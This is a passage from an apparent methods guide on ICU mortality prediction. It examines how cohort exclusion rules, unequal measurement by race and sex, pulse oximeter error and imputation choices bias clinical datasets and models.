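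Some studies go further and exclude anyone with more than one ICU stay in the same hospital admission, as *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) does. A hospital could not apply this rule at the bedside, because nobody knows during a patient's first stay whether the patient will return to the ICU. This is a worse problem than losing deaths from the data.

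### A minimum length of stay

A model that uses two days of data needs patients who stayed at least two days. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* gives two other reasons for a 48-hour minimum stay. The minimum allows patients time to stabilise, and it excludes those admitted to the ICU only for monitoring under a local protocol, for example after a clot-dissolving drug. The article acknowledges that the rule may make the model less representative.

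Uddin and colleagues give an unusually full account of what a 48-hour rule does to the first stays of adults in MIMIC-IV.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Stayed at least 48 hours (the cohort) | 31,142 |
| Left the ICU before 48 hours and survived to hospital discharge | 31,292 |
| Died in the ICU before 48 hours | 1,994 |
| Left the ICU before 48 hours and died later in hospital | 926 |
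| Length of stay or outcome missing | 12 |

The rule removes the patients who recovered or died fastest. Of the patients it removed, 91% left the hospital alive and 2,920 died. In the remaining cohort, 13.4% died in hospital, about 4,170 people, so the excluded patients accounted for 41% of all deaths. Without the rule, the hospital death rate would have been about 11%.

The effect on reported mortality can be much larger. Sauer and colleagues put ICU mortality in AmsterdamUMCdb at 9.9%, while Rockenschaub and colleagues put it at 15.8% after leaving out short stays. They predicted death after 24 hours in the ICU and dropped every patient who had died or left by hour 30, to exclude patients who were about to die or go to a ward anyway. That left 10,535 of 20,636 stays, of which 1,660 ended in death.

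If 9.9% of the 20,636 stays ended in death, there were about 2,040 deaths. The rule then removed about 10,100 stays, of which some 380 ended in death. That is a death rate below 4%, which fits quick recoveries after surgery. Both 9.9% and 15.8% are correct, but the first is the death rate for all the stays and the second is the rate for those the rule kept. A hospital that ran the model on all its admissions would be using it on thousands of low-risk patients of a kind left out of the training data.

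The direction of the change depends on the hospital. In MIMIC-IV, the longer stays had a lower death rate, although the two teams used different releases and may have counted patients differently.

### Complete measurements

Dropping patients with missing data is the easiest way to avoid filling the gaps. Mild versions of this exclusion remove only patients with almost no data. The 2026 benchmark mentioned above requires 15 records per patient. Rockenschaub and colleagues required measurements in at least four separate hours and no gap longer than 12 hours between measurements. These requirements, together with their rules on age, invalid times and stays under six hours, removed 7% of 334,812 stays.

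Requiring a particular test result can exclude nearly all patients from a study. Ellen and colleagues demonstrate this on eICU with a hypothetical team studying whether heart strain raises the risk of death in sepsis. The team measures heart strain by troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. It excludes patients with known heart disease, then those without sepsis, and finally those without a troponin result.

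| | Start | No known heart disease | Sepsis | Troponin result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 |
| Mean age | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| Mean severity score (APACHE IV) | 57.3 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 76.3 |
| White | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Severity rises when the team selects patients with sepsis (SMD 0.5), as it should, since sepsis is a severe illness. The troponin step raises the average age by 4.5 years (SMD 0.3), severity again (0.3), and the share of White patients by 7.3 percentage points (0.2 for race as a whole), without a similar justification.

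A troponin result existed for 7.0% of White sepsis patients, 5.6% of Black patients, 3.0% of Asian patients and 1.7% of Hispanic patients, which left 11 of the 666 Hispanic patients. Unequal testing is probably not the whole explanation. Ellen and colleagues cite a study of 37 million emergency visits in which the odds of a troponin test for Hispanic patients were 0.92 times those for White patients, compared with about 0.22 times in eICU. Some hospitals may not have reported their troponin results to eICU. If those hospitals treated more Hispanic patients, the rule would remove these patients even if they had been tested as often as anyone else.

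Including only tested patients can also distort a study's results. Suppose doctors test most old patients with sepsis but test young ones only when they look very ill. The young patients in the tested group are then sicker than young sepsis patients in general, so age appears to matter less for survival than it does. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, and a larger sample does not remove it.

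The case also shows two weaknesses of the SMD as a warning sign. First, it can miss large changes in small groups. The Asian share halved at the troponin step, from 1.9% to 0.9%, but the SMD for that share alone is only 0.09, just under the threshold. Second, each cohort is a subset of the one before, so a rule that removes few patients can hardly move the average, however unusual those patients are. In the MIMIC-IV example, Ellen and colleagues next removed 4,006 patients who had no creatinine result or stayed less than 12 hours. The largest SMD was 0.03, but ICU deaths fell from 4,881 to 4,138, so 18.5% of the removed patients died in the ICU, against 6.7% of those kept. Researchers should therefore compare the removed patients with those kept, as well as the cohort before with the cohort after.

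### Known race or ethnicity

Researchers comparing groups often drop patients of unknown race because they have no group to put them in. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), a study of how often staff measure different patients, kept these patients, who made up 3,440 of the 23,426 in its MIMIC-III cohort. It reports the counts needed to see what effect dropping them would have, including deaths within the first five days in the ICU.

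| Ethnicity | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19,986 | 375 | 1.9% |
| Not recorded | 3,440 | 89 | 2.6% |
| All | 23,426 | 464 | 2.0% |

Dropping the unknowns would remove 15% of the patients and 19% of the deaths. The difference between the two death rates is 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.026 × 0.974 / 3,440 + 0.019 × 0.981 / 19,986) ≈ 0.006,

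or 0.6 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Other personal details show the same pattern. Among the 1,593 patients with no marital status on file, 4.8% died, compared with 1.8% of the rest. Perhaps staff have less opportunity to ask the sickest patients, though the counts cannot confirm this.

Excluding patients with no recorded ethnicity changes the overall death rate only from 2.0% to 1.9%, but comparisons between groups are more sensitive to it. Only 25 of the recorded deaths were of Black patients, while 89 were of patients with no recorded ethnicity. If even 15 of those 89 were Black, estimates of the Black death rate, or of how many of those deaths a model misses, could change considerably. A better approach is to keep patients of unknown ethnicity in the training data, exclude them only from calculations that require it, and report their outcomes separately.

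### What to report

Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tried to rebuild the cohorts of 28 published studies that predicted death from MIMIC data. They worked from the papers' descriptions and did not contact the researchers. Only 3 of the 28 studies had published their code. In half of their 38 experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, and the largest difference was 11,767 patients. Many papers did not state the minimum stay, the age that counted as adult, or how they handled readmissions. Several studies of death within a year reported death rates more than ten percentage points below those in the rebuilt cohorts, probably because they had excluded everyone who died in hospital without saying so.

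Counts can be wrong even in a careful paper. Shi and colleagues also required patients to have an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously. They list 25,606 patients without one, but give 23,094 as the total excluded for any reason. If both numbers count the same people, at least one is wrong.

A reader needs the following for each rule:

- The exact condition. Johnson, Pollard and Mark found "at least 1 heart rate observation" far more useful than "excluded patients missing data".
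- The number of patients removed, their death rate, and their make-up by age, sex and race, next to the same figures for the patients who remain.
- The point in the stay at which staff could know whether a patient meets the condition.
- The code, since a phrase like "medical ICU patients" can refer either to the unit where the patient lay or to the team that treated them.

Dewidar and Al-Zubaidi, in *Reporting of equity in observational epidemiology*, reviewed studies that were explicitly about health equity and found that only 6% had a flow diagram showing how disadvantaged groups fared at each step of the study. According to Ellen and colleagues, the EQUATOR Network's 2025 reporting guideline, *STROBE-EQUITY*, recommends diagrams like their own.

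### When restriction is right

Restricting the dataset to certain patients is right when the hospital will use the model only on such patients and staff can recognise them at the moment of prediction. The 48-hour rule of Uddin and colleagues meets both conditions. Their model estimates the risk of death for patients still in the ICU after 48 hours, which any nurse can check, and they state that it is not intended for anyone else. Excluding 2,920 deaths is therefore not a flaw in the model, but the hospital needs another way to assess patients in their first two days.

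Similarly, *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* excludes patients with burns because their physiology and treatment differ from those of other ICU patients. This exclusion does no harm in a hospital that sends burns patients to a specialist unit. Even excluding patients who died can be fine. The extubation study can drop those who died on the ventilator because staff never took them off it, so they had no extubation outcome to predict.

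A selection rule is flawed if it depends on what happens after the prediction is made. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) predicts from the first day of data whether an ICU stay will last more than four days. It drops patients who died in the ICU, stayed longer than 21 days, or returned within 48 hours, and then describes the remaining patients as "representative of the broader ICU patient population". Nobody can identify the excluded patients on day one, so the model would have to make predictions for them too. The 30-hour rule in Amsterdam has a milder version of the same flaw. At hour 24 staff do not know for certain who will die or leave in the next six hours, so the published AUROC was measured on a group that they could not have identified at that point.

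If a rule fails the test, a team can often change the study design instead of the cohort, by predicting earlier in the stay or by accepting patients with gaps in their data and estimating the missing values. Reweighting gives more influence in training to groups that lost many patients. This can restore a group's share of the data, but the model still has only 11 Hispanic patients to learn from.

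## Checking who gets measured

Nurses may chart forty blood pressures on the first day for one patient and twenty for another in the same cohort. If such differences follow race, sex or age, a model learns from more detailed data on some groups than on others. A measurement audit checks for these differences before anyone fills in missing values or trains a model.

### Counting readings and empty hours

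Shi and colleagues audited MIMIC-III in four steps. They covered 11 vital signs and 35 laboratory tests over the first five days in the ICU and compared groups mainly over the first 24 hours.

1. *Set an expected schedule.* Nurses at the Boston hospital validate monitor readings about once an hour, so the team expected one value of each vital sign in every hour. Laboratory tests have no schedule, because doctors order them as the need arises.
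2. *Count.* For each patient, the team counted the recorded values of every vital sign and test. For vital signs it also counted the hours without a value, from 0 to 24 on the first day. Without a schedule nobody can say that a laboratory result is missing, so for those tests the team counted only results.
3. *Merge values that come from one measurement.* A single blood pressure measurement gives a systolic, a diastolic and a mean pressure. The team averaged the counts for such groups so that one measurement did not count three times.
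4. *Compare groups of patients,* after adjusting for how ill they were.

Whether a measurement counts as missing depends on how often it was scheduled. On average, patients had no temperature on file for about 15 of their first 24 hours, probably because nurses did not plan to take one every hour, not because they forgot. A team auditing its own hospital should take the schedule for each vital sign from the unit's protocol.

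The check should also count only the hours each patient spent in the unit. If a patient dies at hour 15 of a 24-hour window, counting the remaining nine hours as missing readings would wrongly suggest that staff neglected the patient. For longer periods, dividing the number of readings by the length of stay corrects for this too.

### Adjusting for how ill patients are

Staff measure sicker patients more often, so a raw difference in how often two groups are measured may only mean that one group is sicker. Shi and colleagues adjusted for this with targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which combines two models. The outcome model uses a patient's group, severity and other facts to predict how many readings the patient gets. The second model uses the same severity and other facts to predict the chance that the patient belongs to the group. TMLE then uses the second model to correct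 the first.

In a hypothetical ICU with 100 patients, half are moderately ill and half are severely ill. Staff treat both groups alike but record 25 readings a day for each moderately ill patient and 35 for each severely ill one.

| | Patients in group A | Patients in group B | Readings per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| Severely ill | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Average readings | 33 | 29 | |

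Group A appears to get four more readings a day than group B, but only because more of its patients are severely ill. A fair comparison compares the average number of daily readings if all 100 patients got group A's treatment with the average if all 100 got group B's.

Suppose the outcome model is poor and ignores severity. It predicts 33 readings for anyone in group A. The second model is good, and gives a moderately ill patient a 0.1 chance of being in group A and a severely ill patient a 0.4 chance. TMLE corrects each prediction as follows:

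corrected prediction = first prediction + *ε* / (chance of being in the group)

TMLE uses the same *ε* for every patient in a group, chosen so that the corrected predictions fit the group's real readings as closely as possible. For group A, the best *ε* is −0.48. The prediction becomes 33 − 0.48/0.1 = 28.2 for moderately ill patients and 33 − 0.48/0.4 = 31.8 for severely ill ones, and the average over all 100 patients is 30. For group B, the model starts at 29 and the best *ε* is 0.72. The average is again 30, which removes the gap of four between the groups.

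The five moderately ill patients in group A strongly influence the correction because each represents ten patients. The corrected predictions for each kind of patient are still wrong (28.2 instead of 25), but their average is right. In a large enough sample, TMLE gives the right average if either of the two models is right. If both are wrong, the average may be wrong too, and TMLE cannot adjust for anything not in the file. Real software usually makes the correction on a transformed scale, but the logic is the same.

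To make it more likely that at least one model was good, Shi and colleagues built both with Super Learner, which tests many algorithms on held-out patients and uses the ones that predict best. They adjusted for age, sex, insurance, language, religion, marital status and two severity scores, including SOFA, which gives each of six organ systems up to four points for how badly it is failing.

Researchers mostly use TMLE to estimate the effect of a treatment, where it makes sense to ask what would have happened if a patient had received the other drug. Nobody assigns race, so it is safer to read these results as differences between groups of patients with similar recorded characteristics. The difference being measured depends on which characteristics the researchers adjust for. If staff took fewer readings from uninsured patients, and Black patients were more often uninsured, adjusting for insurance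 would remove that part of the gap from the results, although Black patients would still have less data.

### Vital signs in MIMIC-III

These are the adjusted averages for the first 24 hours that Shi and colleagues report for White and Black patients.

| | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure readings | 34.2 | 32.8 | 4% fewer |
| Oxygen saturation readings | 30.6 | 28.8 | 6% fewer |
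| Temperature readings | 11.7 | 9.7 | 18% fewer |
| Haematocrit tests (share of red cells in the blood) | 2.75 | 2.49 | 9% fewer |
| Hours without an oxygen saturation | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 more |
| Hours without a temperature | 14.9 | 15.8 | 0.9 more |

Hispanic patients had 32.4 blood pressure readings, also fewer than White patients. Apart from haematocrit, laboratory tests showed no consistent difference by race. Insurance, language, religion and marital status showed no consistent pattern either.

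White patients had an oxygen saturation reading on file in 21.4 of the 24 hours and Black patients in 20.9. That half-hour difference explains about 0.7 of the 1.8 missing readings. The other 1.1 are missing because Black patients had fewer repeat readings in hours that already had one, so a team that only looked for blank hours would miss most of the gap.

Older patients had more vital signs recorded and fewer laboratory tests. Patients aged 65 or over had 12.2 temperature readings, compared with 9.7 for those aged 18 to 30. A simpler analysis, apparently unadjusted, gave 12.5 and 8.9, so adjusting for severity and other factors removed almost a third of the gap. Men had 12.2 temperature readings and women had 11.3.

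The effect of these differences on patients is unclear because the counts include only the monitor readings that a nurse validated. A Black patient with 28.8 oxygen readings on file was on the same kind of monitor all day as a White patient with 30.6. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and workload affect how many readings nurses validate. Temperature is probably a better sign of attention, since taking it often requires a nurse to act, and it shows the largest gap.

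In the first five days, 1.7% of Black patients died, compared with 1.8% of White patients, so there is no sign that the less measured group fared worse. But with only 25 deaths among Black patients, the cohort was too small to detect a modest difference.

### The arterial line rule

Shi and colleagues included only patients with an arterial line, to ensure that vital signs were continuously available. Doctors use these lines for patients who have unstable blood pressure or need frequent blood samples, and routinely for heart surgery. The results therefore do not cover the many ICU patients who never had one.

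The rule could also distort the comparison in either direction. If doctors gave Black patients a line only when they were very ill, the Black patients in the cohort would be sicker than the White ones in ways that the severity scores might miss. Sicker patients should have more readings, so the real gap would be larger than the reported one. Troponin testing can cause the same collider bias in sepsis studies.

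Heart surgery could instead exaggerate the gap. The patients with the most temperature readings were older, male and White, as heart surgery patients often are. Nearly all heart surgery patients have arterial lines, and staff watch their temperature closely while they warm up after the operation. Shi and colleagues report no strong pattern by care unit, which counts against this explanation, but they do not list unit, diagnosis or admission type among the variables they adjusted for. Repeating the comparison separately for surgical and medical patients would show whether surgery explains the gap.

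### Predicting death from the measurement pattern

The same team tested whether the measurement pattern predicts death in the ICU within the next 12 hours. They gave one model only the counts and empty hours, another the values and baseline characteristics, and a third everything. Because few patients die in any 12-hour period, they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all cut-offs. Guessing would score 0.019.

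| Inputs | AUROC (95% interval) | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement pattern only | 0.76 (0.74–0.77) | 0.10 |
| Values only | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 0.19 |

A model can thus rank patients fairly well from how often staff recorded their blood pressure, without any of the readings. The counts reflect how staff respond when a patient gets worse. Adding the pattern of measurement to the values improved the ranking by almost nothing, though, and the difference between 0.85 and 0.86 was not statistically significant. Most of the pattern's information about risk is apparently already in the values.

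This experiment does not link the racial gap in measurement to deaths. Shi and colleagues say that would require analyzing whether differences in measurement explain any differences in mortality between groups. The count is a problem for anyone building a model because it is a useful predictor that also varies by race, so a model may treat a lower count as a sign of lower risk.

### Lactate and glucose in sepsis

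An audit of a different test, lactate, at the same hospital had a different result. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) studied 15,601 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019. They examined who had a lactate test on the first day in the ICU, again using TMLE, and who had more tests afterwards. They adjusted for factors including severity, other illnesses, the source of infection, fluids and the type of admission.

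Black patients were more likely than White patients to have their lactate measured on day 1, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.34). If 60% of White patients were tested, that ratio would mean about 64% of comparable Black patients were tested. Asian and Hispanic patients, women, and patients with limited English did not differ clearly from their reference groups.

The number of repeat tests did not clearly differ by race, but women had 6% fewer than men. Patients with private insurance had 7% more than others, and patients with planned admissions had 70% more. In their discussion, Pradhan and colleagues describe the last two groups as having fewer repeat tests, but their results table and abstract give the higher figures.

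Two other details affect how far the study can be trusted. Its table of 15,601 patients lists a day-1 lactate for every one of them, so the comparison of tested and untested patients must come from a larger group, whose size is unclear. The article also reports that 14.6% of patients had no specified race, although the selection rules excluded such patients. If they were counted in the White reference group, the comparison by race is less reliable than it looks.

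Glucose showed a similar pattern to lactate. *Variation in monitoring* (Teotia, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studied 24,927 MIMIC-IV stays with sepsis and found no difference by race in who had a glucose test on day 1, but 91% of the patients had one, which left little room for a gap. Afterwards, Black patients had 6% more tests than White patients, Hispanic patients 11% more, and men 6% more than women. The study adjusted for whether patients had diabetes, which was more common among Black patients (18.6%) than White patients (11.4%), but not for how severe it was, so worse diabetes could account for some of the extra tests.

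### How both results can hold

The findings on vital signs and on sepsis tests are compatible because they describe different decisions. Nurses chart vital signs routinely, many times a day, and how often they do so depends on workload and the unit's habits. Doctors order a lactate for a particular reason, and sepsis guidelines recommend it, which leaves less room for testing patients differently. Shi and colleagues also found little difference by race in laboratory tests, so the audits mostly agree where they overlap.

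They also studied different patients, with arterial lines in one case and sepsis in the other, and adjusted for different facts. The type of admission may matter a good deal. Among Pradhan's patients, 20.0% of White patients had a planned admission, compared with 11.1% of the others. Planned patients had 1.7 times as many repeat lactates. Suppose that staff treated the two groups identically otherwise. The average for patients who were not White, divided by the average for White patients, would still be

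(0.889 + 0.111 × 1.7) / (0.800 + 0.200 × 1.7) ≈ 0.95.

An audit that left out the type of admission would therefore find about 5% fewer tests among patients who were not White, a gap as large as those in blood pressure and oxygen readings in MIMIC-III. The calculation uses figures for lactate tests in sepsis, so it cannot show that admission type caused those gaps, but it shows that a little confounding could produce gaps of that size. Confounding would have to be much stronger to explain the 18% gap in temperature readings.

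### What a remaining gap means

A gap that remains after adjustment may come from a difference in need that the file does not record, from the unit where the patient lay, or from the charting, so it does not prove unequal care. The gap may also be too small to matter clinically. With thousands of patients, a difference of one or two readings a day can be highly significant statistically, and Pradhan and colleagues warn that the differences they found may have no clinical importance. More testing is also not always better, because every blood sample burdens the patient.

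Groups can be tested at the same rate and still receive unequal care. In the lactate study, patients who were not White had a higher median lactate on the first day than White patients (2.5 against 2.2 millimoles per litre) and received more fluid, although the median SOFA score was the same in both groups. If the patients who were not White were sicker than the score suggests, they would have needed more testing than White patients.

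A hospital that wants to change its care needs to know what causes the gap, and would have to observe its staff or ask them to find out. A team that only wants to train a model on the records mainly needs to know how large the gap is, because the model will learn from the uneven data whatever the cause.

### Pulse oximeters and the missing blood gases

Unequal testing matters most when the test is the only way to find an error in another measurement. The standard check on a pulse oximeter is an arterial blood gas, a laboratory test that directly measures oxygen saturation in blood from an artery. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in five American databases: MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU and two from hospitals in Atlanta.

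The study paired the first blood gas of each hospital visit with the closest oximeter reading from the five minutes before, giving 87,971 pairs. Overall, 6.9% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients and 4.9% of Asian and White patients had hidden hypoxaemia, meaning a true saturation below 88% while the oximeter read 88% or more. The table shows the rate for patients with similar oximeter readings.

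| Oximeter reading | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88–92% | 22.8% | 26.1% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| 93–96% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 97–100% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

A reassuring oxygen reading can be wrong in any group, but it is less reliable for Black patients. Of every 1,000 Black patients with a reading of 93–96%, about 109 would have dangerously low oxygen, compared with about 65 of every 1,000 White patients. The figures for Hispanic and Asian patients with low readings are much less certain because they come from fewer than 200 people each.

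The likely reason is that melanin in the skin makes the oximeter read too high. Wong and colleagues attribute the error to how the devices are tested. The US regulator, the FDA, accepts an oximeter whose readings are within two to three percentage points of the true value about two thirds of the time, and its 2013 guidance allowed test groups with as few as two people with dark skin. None of these studies had data on skin colour, and race is only a rough stand-in for it.

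Patients with hidden hypoxaemia also died more often than those without it. The death rates were 20.6% against 14.7% among Black patients, and 26.1% against 15.0% among White patients. The study cannot determine the cause. Staff may have given too little oxygen to patients who seemed to have enough, or severe illness may both distort the reading and raise the risk of death.

A higher average reading could have similar effects. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, a study of about 3,000 ICU patients on extra oxygen in Boston found average oximeter readings of 97.6% for Black patients and 96.7% for White patients. If staff adjust the oxygen until the reading reaches a target, a patient whose device reads too high gets less oxygen.

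### Who can be checked

All of these error rates come from patients who had a blood gas, and some groups had one more often than others. Across the five databases combined, White patients had a blood gas in 5.6% of hospital visits, Asian patients in 3.4%, Black patients in 2.8% and Hispanic patients in 1.9%.

The difference between 5.6% and 2.8% is unadjusted, and much of it may not come from staff treating similar patients differently. The two Atlanta databases include patients outside intensive care, most of whom never need a blood gas. In a supplement, Wong and colleagues give separate figures for the three public databases, 7.2% for White and 4.0% for Black patients, and describe these as covering only ICU patients. But the figures cover 699,111 visits, and the three databases together held only about 330,000 ICU stays, so the count probably includes ordinary hospital admissions too.

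The untested patients also differed in age, averaging 58 among White patients, 52 among Black patients, 44 among Hispanic patients and 36 among Asian patients. Many of the younger ones may have been in hospital to give birth. Wong and colleagues point out that severity scores were similar across races, but these scores date from the first blood gas, so they cover only tested patients and don't establish that the untested ones were equally ill.

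A later study by an overlapping team deals with most of these problems. In *Differences in Arterial Blood Gas Testing by Race and Sex*, Matos, Alwakeel and colleagues (2025) analysed 184,178 ICU admissions to 161 hospitals, drawn from the three public databases and Duke University's records. They adjusted for SOFA score, age, hospital and other factors. In their data, 35.0% of admissions had a blood gas test, which also suggests that the earlier percentages covered far more than intensive care.

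| Compared with White patients, or with men | Odds ratio of any test | Ratio of repeat tests |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Hispanic | 0.92 | not given in the abstract |
| Women | 0.93 | 0.95 |

If 35% of White patients had a test, an odds ratio of 0.86 would mean that about 32% of comparable Black patients did. This gap is much smaller than the raw one, but it persists within hospitals. Black patients also waited longer for the first test. Matos and colleagues found the same pattern among patients with arterial lines, whose blood staff can draw without another needle, so difficulty drawing blood is unlikely to explain it.

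The adjusted gap may even be too small, because SOFA's lung score depends on the oxygen pressure measured in a blood gas. In the supplement to the 2021 study, patients with a blood gas averaged about 1.3 of the four possible lung points, and patients without one averaged about 0.3. Part of this difference is real, since doctors test patients who struggle to breathe. But researchers commonly score an organ as normal when its data are missing. A patient who should have had a blood gas and did not would then look healthier than they were, and the missing test would look justified.

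The device's error can also reduce testing. Suppose a unit orders a blood gas whenever the oximeter falls below 92%, whatever the patient's race. A Black patient and a White patient both have a true saturation of 88%, but the oximeter reads 93% for the Black patient and 90% for the White patient, so only the White patient gets the test. Under this rule, patients whose oximeters overestimate more are tested less often, even though equal readings are treated the same. The missing blood gases count as missing at random, because the recorded reading alone decides who gets a test. But nobody with a reading of 92% or more has a blood gas, so the records can't be used to estimate how many of those patients have low oxygen. Wong and colleagues think it plausible that unequal testing made them miss more cases among Asian, Black and Hispanic patients.

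Data that include only tested patients can hide the gap altogether. *BOLD*, a public dataset that pairs blood gases with oximeter readings taken up to 90 minutes apart, averages 4.7 pairs per Black patient and 4.5 per White patient. Because the dataset excludes patients who never had a blood gas, a researcher who audited only *BOLD* would conclude that staff test Black patients slightly more.

Such differences remain in a model's inputs even when race is left out of the data. The eICU study *Bias in vital signs* matched Black, Hispanic and White patients on diagnosis, age, sex and severity, and found that models could still learn a patient's race or ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation alone.

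Researchers disagree about how much additional blood gas testing would help. Wong and colleagues call it a stopgap because the test is invasive and the solution is a better device. Matos and colleagues consider equitable testing the best strategy until manufacturers produce oximeters that correct for skin tone. Chesley and Anesi (2025), in *The saga of equitable oxygen saturation measurement continues*, note that the medical profession has known about the oximeters' error for nearly four decades and might have been expected to order more blood gases as a result.

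More testing now would improve future databases but not existing ones. In the study by Matos and colleagues, 65% of ICU admissions had no blood gas. For those admissions, the oximeter reading is the only recorded measure of oxygen saturation, and nobody can tell which of those readings were too high.

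## Handling the missing values

Mrs. Harlan, the pneumonia patient whose doctors never ordered a lactate, has about 27 blanks among her 67 laboratory columns. Most prediction models need a number in every column, so a team has to leave her out or fill the blanks with estimates, which is called imputation. An estimated lactate of 1 would make her look safe and an estimate of 4 would make her look very ill, and the team cannot tell from her record which is closer to the truth.

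| Method | What the model receives for her lactate | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete patients | Nothing, since she is not in the training data | Patients with gaps resemble patients without them |
| Normal value | A healthy level, about 1 | Staff skip the test only when the result would be normal |
| Last value carried forward | Her latest earlier result, if she has one | Her lactate has not changed since |
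| Population mean | The average of all recorded lactates | Untested patients resemble tested ones |
| Group mean | The average recorded lactate in her group, such as women | Untested women resemble tested women |
| Multiple imputation | Several plausible values, estimated from her other results | Her other results account for the missing test |
| Missingness indicator | A filled-in value, plus an input that marks it as missing | Staff skip the test for the same reasons wherever the model runs |

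Dropping patients with incomplete records would leave almost no one, because the average patient lacks 27 of 67 results. It would also leave the hospital without a prediction for anyone whose record has a gap. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) notes that for patients who reach an emergency department after a high-energy accident, a model that needs every input must either leave out useful ones or serve only some of the patients.

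Evidence is mixed on how dropping patients affects differences between groups. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) removed values from non-medical datasets. On average, dropping incomplete rows gave the fairest models, and filling blanks with the most common value or with values from similar rows gave the least fair. Jeanselme and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found mean imputation fairer than dropping rows.

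Filling in a normal value suits a test that doctors skip in patients who look well. But many ICU patients who recover quickly have raised lactate, so filling in Mrs. Harlan's missing lactate as 1 mmol/L could make her look healthier than a typical survivor.

Carrying the last value forward works while that value is recent. In MIMIC-III, Jeanselme and colleagues counted an average of 5.24 test orders on the first day for Black patients and 5.86 for others, 5.54 for women and 6.03 for men, and 5.67 for publicly insured patients and 6.11 for privately insured ones. The number of *distinct* tests hardly differed, so patients in each group have results for about the same number of different tests, but the latest results are probably older in the groups with fewer orders. These are raw counts, and differences in illness may explain part of the gaps.

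### Multiple imputation step by step

Medical statisticians often recommend multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), which estimates each missing value from the patient's other values. For the lactate column it works as follows:

1. Fill every blank in the table with its column's median.
2. Take the patients with a real lactate and fit a regression that predicts lactate from the other 66 columns.
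3. For each patient without a lactate, draw a random value from the range that the regression makes plausible. Using the prediction itself would make the filled-in values look more certain than they are.
4. Do the same for every other column with blanks, using the newly filled values, and go round the whole table several times.
5. Repeat everything to get several complete tables, train a model on each, and average their predictions for a new patient.

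Jeanselme and colleagues ran multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) with ten iterations, producing ten imputed tables. They also ran Group MICE, which adds the patient's group, such as ethnicity, to the regressions.

The regression in step 2 is fitted only to tested patients, so MICE assumes that gaps are missing at random. Of the 100 patients with normal blood pressure, 40 had a lactate result, and those results averaged 2.0. With blood pressure as the only other column, MICE would fill the 60 blanks with values around 2.0, even if the true average for those patients was 1.0. Making ten tables would not correct this, because the filled-in values in all ten would still centre on 2.0.

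New patients' records also have missing values, and the hospital may fill them in differently from the research team. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) therefore treats development and deployment as separate stages, each with its own method for handling missing values, and allows the reason values are missing to differ between the two.

### Three ways that care leaves gaps in one group's data

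Jeanselme and colleagues describe three ways in which medical care can produce more gaps in one group than in another.

- *Limited access.* Insurance, distance or working hours keep some people from care that others receive. Someone whose insurance does not cover an annual check-up arrives at the hospital with no check-up results on file.
- *Guidelines built on other groups.* Doctors test when a recorded sign crosses a limit, but the limit comes from research on different people. Heart disease research long concentrated on men, so a woman whose symptoms differ may never trigger the test. A rule that orders a blood gas whenever the oximeter falls below 92% does the same to patients whose oximeters read too high.
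- *Testing on suspicion.* Doctors order a test, or write down its result, only when they expect it to be abnormal. Their suspicion often rests on something that nobody charts, such as how the patient looks. Jeanselme and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

The best way to fill in a missing value depends on why it is missing. If the only cause is limited access to testing, unrelated to how ill people are, then a group's untested members resemble its tested ones, and the group's average is a good estimate. If doctors followed a guideline when deciding whom to test, whether a value is missing depends on a recorded sign, which MICE can use. If they tested on suspicion, it depends on the missing value itself or on something nobody recorded, and the recorded data alone cannot correct for that.

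A simulation in the same study mostly fits this reasoning. Jeanselme and colleagues generated 10,100 patients with two measurements each. About 1% belonged to a disadvantaged group whose disease presented differently. The researchers deleted values of one measurement to imitate limited access to care, a guideline that fit poorly, or testing only when disease was suspected. They then filled in the missing values, trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to a probability) and repeated this 100 times.

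MICE and Group MICE had similar AUROCs over the whole population. When access was limited, however, their AUROCs in the disadvantaged group differed by 0.1, and Group MICE left the smaller gap between groups. Missingness indicators did harm in that case. When the guideline fit poorly, plain MICE was better, perhaps because the group variable only added noise. When doctors tested on suspicion, neither method was clearly better, but missingness indicators helped.

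The simulation has only two measurements and a very small minority, so the sizes of these differences mean little for a real ICU. But it does show that adding more information to the imputation is not always the safe choice.

### The error of a group mean

Filling blanks with a group's own average looks fairer than using everyone's average, because it does not force one group's typical value on another. A short calculation gives the error of this method. For the patients without a result, the average squared difference between the filled-in value and the true one is

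error = Var(unseen values) + (*ρσ* / √(*α*(1 − *α*)))².

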